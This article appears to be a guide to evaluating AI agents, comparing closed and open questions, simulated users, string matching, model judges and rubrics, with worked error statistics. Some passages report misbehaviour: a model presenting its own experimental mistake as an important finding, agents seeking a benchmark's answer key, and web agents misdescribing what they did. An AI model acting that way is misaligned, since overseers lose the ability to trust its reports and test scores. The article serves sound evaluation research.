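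This doesn't show that short-answer scores in particular are a poor guide to open work, because Epoch's index combines many benchmarks, including tests of software engineering, and a combined score can hide opposite strengths. In Lee's breakdown of the earlier pair, for example, GPT-6 Astra led on the whole index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering against Fable 5.1's 167. Settling the question would require comparing the models' work with their scores on short-answer tests alone.

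The choice of open tasks also matters. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. Epoch's tasks come from one small research organisation. A company might learn more from the GDPx ranking if it needs contracts reviewed, and more from Epoch's if it needs research planned.

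In the October results, Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that called for judgement or for picking up a pattern from examples. But tasks like coding and graphic design differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of how clearly a task is defined. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Specifying the limit in the question would have prevented the mistake, but it would also have hidden GPT-6 Astra's weakness.

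Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a similar pattern in GPT-6.2 Astra. He thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and is most useful when the user sets up the task so that it doesn't have to. A closed question sets up the task in this way. This is a commentator's judgement, based partly on other users' reactions, but it would explain how a model could do very well on exact questions and disappoint people who write ordinary ones.

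A more direct test would take a set of real requests and write a closed version of each. The same agents would answer both versions, with people grading the open responses and a program grading the closed ones. If both sets of grades ranked the agents the same way, a developer could use the closed versions alone to choose between agents for requests of that kind. The result wouldn't apply to requests that can't be rewritten in closed form.

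### Whether the wording gives the test away

A question about a co-author's former job in West Bengal seems unlike anything a person would ask, so an agent might infer that it is being tested. It might then search for longer than it would for a user, or look for the benchmark's answers. The work on leaks found that agents have sometimes looked for a test's answer key, which they would hardly do unless they suspected they were being tested.

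This doesn't show that the wording made the agents suspicious, because benchmarks also surround their questions with unusual instructions. GAIA requires a "FINAL ANSWER" marker, and the original BrowseComp prompt requires a confidence percentage. To separate the causes, a tester could give agents natural and contrived questions with the same instructions, then compare how often they mention a test and how much they search.

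Closed wording implies that exactly one answer exists and that the agent can find it, even if the agent never thinks about tests. A user's request doesn't imply this, so an agent that has learned to keep trying until it finds an answer that fits may be slow to report that there isn't one. Test makers could check for this by including some questions with no valid answer and requiring the agent to explain why there is none, so that it couldn't pass by returning nothing.

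### Putting a user back into the test

Microsoft researchers have tried to test whether an agent asks about a vague request, an ability that rewritten questions no longer test, while keeping the answers checkable. *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents ConDABench, a set of 1,420 data analysis problems in which the agent can question a simulated user.

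One example concerns low-budget horror films. An article might report that the ratings of these films have almost no relation to their budgets, with a correlation of −0.1259. A model turns that finding into a question and a reference answer. The question doesn't define "low-budget" because the article doesn't, but the agent needs a budget threshold to get the same number.

The researchers recover such details by having a second model write code that reproduces the published result, using the question and the data but not the answer. A reviewing model compares the code's output with the answer, gives hints such as trying a different threshold, and checks that the hints don't reveal the result. In this example, the process arrives at a budget below $1,000,000.

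The simulated user is another model, which has the question, the data and the code but not the answer. The user gives the threshold for "low-budget" only if the agent asks what the term means. The conversation ends when the agent commits to an answer, even a wrong one. A model judge then compares it with the reference answer, because some answers are charts or written findings. The judge agreed with people on 88% of a checked set.

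This design avoids much of the artificial detail in closed questions. The problems come from 338 articles, notebooks and scientific papers, so each one starts from something an analyst thought worth reporting. The writers don't have to put every choice into the question, because the code stores the choices until the agent needs them. With the same method, the user in the example with five ages could ask only how spread out the ages are, and an agent that asked about the missing value and the divisor could reach 17.08.

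The process also rejects many questions. Models produced 2,398 questions from the articles, but the code reproduced the answers to only 1,420 of them (59%). Often the article's claim didn't follow from the data alone, or somebody had updated the data since. Experts checked 275 of the remaining problems and found that 93% needed no correction. The process shows only that the recovered threshold leads to the same result, so the article's writer may have used a different one.

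The results suggest that asking more questions isn't always better. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had some of the shortest conversations. GPT-4.1 had a similar success rate but needed much longer conversations, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had long conversations and lower scores. Even o3 scored 54% on the 103 problems for which the code had been hardest to recover. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison shows why a tester should record both how many questions the agent asked and whether they helped.

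Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user never changes its mind and never makes a fully exploratory request, such as asking for insights about the data. Its intent is also always definite, because it has the code. A person who asks how spread out five ages are may not know whether to divide by *n* or *n* − 1. A helpful agent might choose one, explain why and give the other figure too. On ConDABench, an agent that chose differently from the code could lose the mark for correctness even if it explained its choice well.

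## When to use a model judge or a rubric instead

Questions that allow more responses leave more to the grader's judgment. The table orders four graders by how much judgment they use.

| Grader | What the question must look like | Cost | Does a rerun give the same verdict? | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | One short answer with few possible forms | Almost nothing | Yes | Rejects correct answers in unexpected wording |
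| String matching, then a judge for the misses | One short answer that people word in many ways | One model call per miss | Yes for matches, nearly always for the rest | The judge forgives a real error |
| Judge with a reference answer | One correct answer, which may take a sentence or more | One model call per response | Nearly always | Repeats gaps in the reference answer, or overrides it |
| Judge with a rubric | Several good responses, with qualities the writer can list | Sometimes more than running the agent | Usually, for each criterion | Misses evidence, or the rubric leaves out a good idea |

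Anthropic advises testers to choose the fastest, most reliable and most scalable method, and puts grading by code first. A tester can therefore start at the top of the table and move down only if the question requires it.

### Matching first, then asking a judge

A match with the reference answer is usually stronger evidence that a response is right than a miss is that it's wrong. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared exact match with human labels on 141 short answers. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Accepting any response that contained a reference answer reduced the number of correct answers rejected to 19, but two wrong answers were also accepted.

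A tester can accept exact matches and pay for a model judge only on answers that don't match. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) grades search questions this way, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. If matching accepts 58% of correct answers and the judge accepts 80% of the correct answers that matching missed, the two together accept about 92%. The matching rule should be strict, because the judge doesn't see answers that have already matched and so can't reject the wrong ones.

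*Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method for KOPA-BENCH, whose 145 tasks require agents to combine data from the live online services of Korean public institutions. For text answers, a program removes spaces and special characters and compares the result with every accepted answer. For numbers, it removes commas, calculates any formula and checks whether the result is approximately equal to the reference answer. A judge then reviews the answers that fail these checks. Open-ended tasks, such as those about law, go directly to the judge.

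In one finance task, the agent must calculate how far a share price of 1,680 won is above a floor of 532 won. The answer is 100 × (1,680 − 532) / 532, or about 215.8%. An agent that answered "about 3.2 times the floor" would fail the number check, but a model judge could recognise that it was right.

But a judge might also accept 218.5%, which has two digits swapped, much as the *TreasuryQA Bench* judge passed answers that were one digit off. For numerical questions, it is safer to send the judge only the answers the program can't read and fail any number outside the tolerance.

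### Why a reference answer makes judging easier

A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether two statements mean the same thing. Without a reference answer, it has to answer the question itself or rely on how plausible the response looks.

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) measured the difference on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. A program calculated the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Six systems answered every question, and Claude Opus 5.5 graded the 4,530 answers under three conditions.

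| What the judge saw besides the question and response | Verdicts that were right | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer and tolerance | 99.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Passages and database queries the system had used | 86.1% | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Nothing | 84.9% | 11.1% | 30.7% |

The results in the lower two rows are worse than they look because only 20.4% of the answers were correct, so a judge that rejected every answer would have been right 79.6% of the time. The passages helped little because many questions asked for a median or a count across hundreds of papers, and the judge received at most eight passages.

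A smaller judge, Qwen3-14B, did much worse without the reference answers. It gave first place to the system that answered from memory, which was the worst of the six and right only 4.2% of the time. Claude's verdicts were also less consistent without the reference answers. When Han and colleagues had it regrade 300 answers, 97.3% of its verdicts stayed the same, compared with 99.7% when it had the reference answers.

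This study also used the reference answers to define what counted as correct, so it shows that the judge applied them well, but not that the answers themselves were right. A judge's own answer is a poor substitute for a checked one, because it may be wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that when judges first answered the question themselves and used that answer as a reference, they graded better if it was correct but worse if it was wrong.

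Lù and colleagues tested model judges that grade web agents without reference answers. Experts labelled 1,302 runs from five benchmarks as successes or failures, and 12 model judges then graded runs using the user's goal and a record of what the agent did.

| Grader | Share of its passes that were right | Share of real successes it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
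| GPT-4o, the judge with the most reliable passes | 69.8% | 83.1% |

The rules underestimated how often agents succeeded, and the judge usually overestimated it. On WebArena, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate of 55.1% according to experts, 30.8% according to the rules, and 64.1% according to the GPT-4o judge. Both the rules and the judge also wrongly ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o.

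The judges often accepted the agent's own account. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one from the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another run, an agent asked to buy a cereal only put it in the basket, but the judge recorded a purchase. The judge models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes. A tester can still reduce the risk by giving the judge the final state of the website, such as the list of orders.

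### How judges fail with a reference answer

With short answers, a model judge can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people labeled 400 short responses that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.95 between the two people, and 0.97 and 0.93 between the judge and each of them.

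Legal answers were harder to judge. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted 0.9%. People considered 72% of the answers correct, so the judge accepted only 85% of the correct ones, which is about the same as the best result for WebArena's evaluator in the October audit. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the reference answer.

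A judge may also override the reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the answer provided. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected responses that matched the new reference. Asking the judges to reason first, showing them examples and giving more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem.

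GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% in the same test. Random replacements are also an extreme case, because they can make the reference answer absurd. The result matters most for questions about recent events, where the reference answer may be right while the judge's knowledge is out of date. Before using a judge on such questions, a tester can try it on a few whose answers changed after the judge's training ended.

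A judge can also make the opposite mistake and follow an incomplete reference answer. Feng and colleagues found 26 answers that a dataset's labels marked wrong but that people judged factually correct. Judges that saw only the reference answers gave these 26 answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

Their own grader, FactForm, accepts answers that match the reference and checks the rest against a short note drawn from Wikipedia. A model writes the note after seeing only the question, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence the evidence. In a test on new questions, FactForm rejected far fewer correct answers than the judges without notes. But it gave wrong answers an average score of 0.073, compared with 0.027 from the strictest of those judges.

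### Applying a rubric to open work

Some responses have no single reference answer, and early attempts to have a model grade them went badly. Before converting InfiAgent-DABench's questions to a closed format, Hu and colleagues ran a pilot on 119 open data-analysis questions. Experts and GPT-4 each scored three models' answers from 0 (barely addresses the problem) to 3 (solves it completely). Their scores matched only 67% of the time, so the researchers decided not to use GPT-4 as the grader.

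That was in early 2024, and the test was quite strict, since a rating of 2 where the expert gave 3 counted as a disagreement, just as a 0 would have. The paper doesn't report how often two experts agreed. A rubric makes the judgement easier by replacing one overall rating with many yes-or-no criteria.

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well current judges apply such criteria in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*. They used 24 investment-banking tasks in which agents produce spreadsheets, slides and documents, graded on a total of 2,464 criteria. Two bankers independently judged whether the agent's work met each criterion. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. The researchers then tested four verifiers, each consisting of a judge and the software that gives it evidence, with Gemini 3 Flash as the model. They repeated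 the test on 24 personal tasks, such as managing a calendar.

| Verifier | What it can inspect | Errors, banking | Errors, personal tasks | Cost to grade all the banking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | The original files and the agent's tools | 9.2% | 5.3% | $9.81 |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from files that changed | 10.3% | 21.8% | $46.73 |
| AutoRubric | The record of the agent's steps, without the files | 11.1% | 7.6% | $80.92 |
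| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, through a fixed series of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% | $53.25 |

Access to the files helped most where the record of steps didn't show the result of the work. On criteria about accounting conventions, Gandalf's error rate was 10.9% and AutoRubric's was 16.2%. On criteria that only required checking a stated figure, the rates were 4.8% and 5.9%. For the personal tasks, the verifier often had to check whether the agent had sent a message or created an event. The record of steps usually showed this, and extracted text showed it less reliably.

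File access alone isn't enough for accurate grading, since Agent-as-a-Judge could open files and still made the most errors on the banking tasks. The verifiers also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of file access. The researchers developed Gandalf themselves and tested only one run per task.

Grading agents can cost more than running them. Running the agents on the 24 banking tasks cost $14.36, and three of the four verifiers cost more than that. AutoRubric was expensive because it sends the whole record again for every criterion. Gandalf grades about half of a task's criteria in one session, which lowers its cost to about 0.4 cents per criterion.

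The choice of model also affects which errors a verifier makes. Switching Gandalf from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-6.1 Sol made it wrongly accept about 92 fewer criteria per pass and wrongly reject 155 more. A tester should therefore use the same judge model for every agent in a comparison. Even then, reruns can differ, because some providers don't let users turn off the randomness in a model's output. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports this for the GPT-5 models.

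### Good ideas that the rubric leaves out

An expert's rubric won't cover every good point a response could make. *SLR-Eval* (2026) neither rewards nor penalizes good points that its rubrics don't cover. In each of its 58 tasks, an agent gets an early proposal for a change to software such as Linux or Kubernetes and has to list the proposal's flaws and suggest fixes. The rubrics come from the discussions in which the projects' own experts reviewed those proposals.

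For example, one Kubernetes proposal was about programs that can run only when all their parts have a processor. Two programs might each need four processors and get two, so that both wait forever. The reviewers noticed this problem, so an agent that finds it earns credit. If an agent found a flaw that none of the reviewers had discussed, the judge would have no reliable way to check whether it was real.

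A criterion scores 1 if the response satisfies it, −1 if the response contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Criteria have weights from 1 to 3. Suppose three criteria have weights of 2, 1 and 3, and a response satisfies the first and third but doesn't address the second. It scores (2 + 0 + 3) / 6, or 0.83. If it contradicted the second, it would score (2 − 1 + 3) / 6, or 0.67. The penalty for contradictions makes it risky for an agent to list as many objections as it can. This penalty lowered Grok 4.6's score at high effort from 0.304 to 0.223.

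Ignoring unlisted ideas is fairer than marking them wrong, but an agent whose ideas were all new and correct would score zero. The score measures how much of the experts' review an agent reproduced, so the top score of 0.447 doesn't mean that more than half of that agent's suggestions were bad. An agent also loses no points for padding that contradicts nothing, although a person would have to read it.

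Three models each judge every criterion three times, and the benchmark uses the median of the nine verdicts. Any two verdicts on whether a response satisfied a criterion agreed 94% of the time on average, and all nine agreed on 86% of criteria. Two people who checked a sample agreed with each other on 89.6% of criteria, and a single model verdict agreed with a person about as often.

### How many verdicts to check by hand

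Checking 100 passes and 100 failures is usually enough to detect a bad grader. In the earlier example of an agent that scored 40%, 95 of the 100 passes and 8 of the 100 failures were real successes, which gave an estimated true rate of 42.8%. The standard error, a measure of how much that estimate would vary between samples, is:

√(0.40² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.60² × 0.08 × 0.92 / 100) = 0.0185

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 39.2% to 46.4%. The original 40% is inside the interval, so the check doesn't show that the score is too low. With 400 passes and 400 failures and the same error rates, the interval would be half as wide, from 41.0% to 44.6%, and would exclude 40%. Both intervals cover only uncertainty about the grading, not the chance that a different set of questions would have suited the agent better or worse.

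*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a similar correction and gives an algorithm for dividing the sample between kinds of response. In this example, checking 70 passes and 130 failures would narrow the interval from ±3.6 points to ±3.5.

A tester with several graders can also focus human labeling on the answers where the graders disagree. Feng and colleagues had people label all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with any of three other judges, plus a sample of 233 from the remaining 831. They gave the sampled answers more weight when calculating error rates, because each also stood for several unchecked ones. Without the weights, the disputed answers would have made the graders look less accurate than they were.

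### Choosing a grader for three questions

The following procedure starts with the cheapest grader:

1. Write several correct responses in different wording, and several likely wrong ones. If a program can separate them, use string matching.
2. If the answer is short but correct wordings keep turning up that the program rejects, send the misses to a judge.
3. If a correct answer takes a sentence or more, give a judge a reference answer that people have checked.
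4. If two good responses could reach different conclusions, write a rubric.
5. Check a sample of passes and failures by hand, and repeat the check whenever the judge model or its instructions change.

A program can grade a question whose answer is a date, such as when the first Harry Potter film premiered in London (4 November 2001). It can recognise the usual ways of writing that date and reject any other date without a model judge. The question should specify a format, because "04/11/2001" could also mean 11 April. If an agent answers "the first Sunday of November 2001", the program can't parse it, but a model judge given the reference answer can accept it.

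The second question asks for every clinical trial of an mRNA vaccine that began in 2024. If the agent has to return registry numbers, a program can compare them with the reference list and calculate F1 over whole items. If it returns the trials' names, a judge can decide whether each one matches an item on the list. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 list items and did better than a measure of word overlap.

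If an agent names a trial that isn't on the reference list, somebody should check whether it qualifies. The tester should add any qualifying trial to the list and regrade every agent, and should count any other as an error. Treating trials that don't qualify as neutral, as *SLR-Eval* would, could let an agent get full marks by listing every vaccine trial it could find.

The last question is the request for advice from someone who drives, has £200,000 to spend and wants to know where to move. Good advisers could recommend different cities, so this needs a rubric. Its criteria might include the following:

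- Every recommended place has homes within the budget, and the response gives a source and date for the prices.
- The response asks about work and family, or says what it has assumed about them.
- It mentions any charges for driving in the places it recommends.
- It gives at least one drawback of each place.

The judge needs access to the pages the response cites. Otherwise it can only check that there is a source, not whether the source supports the price. Before the tester runs the whole test, two people should apply the rubric to about 20 responses. If they often disagree about a criterion, its wording is probably too vague for a model to apply reliably, and the tester should reword it.
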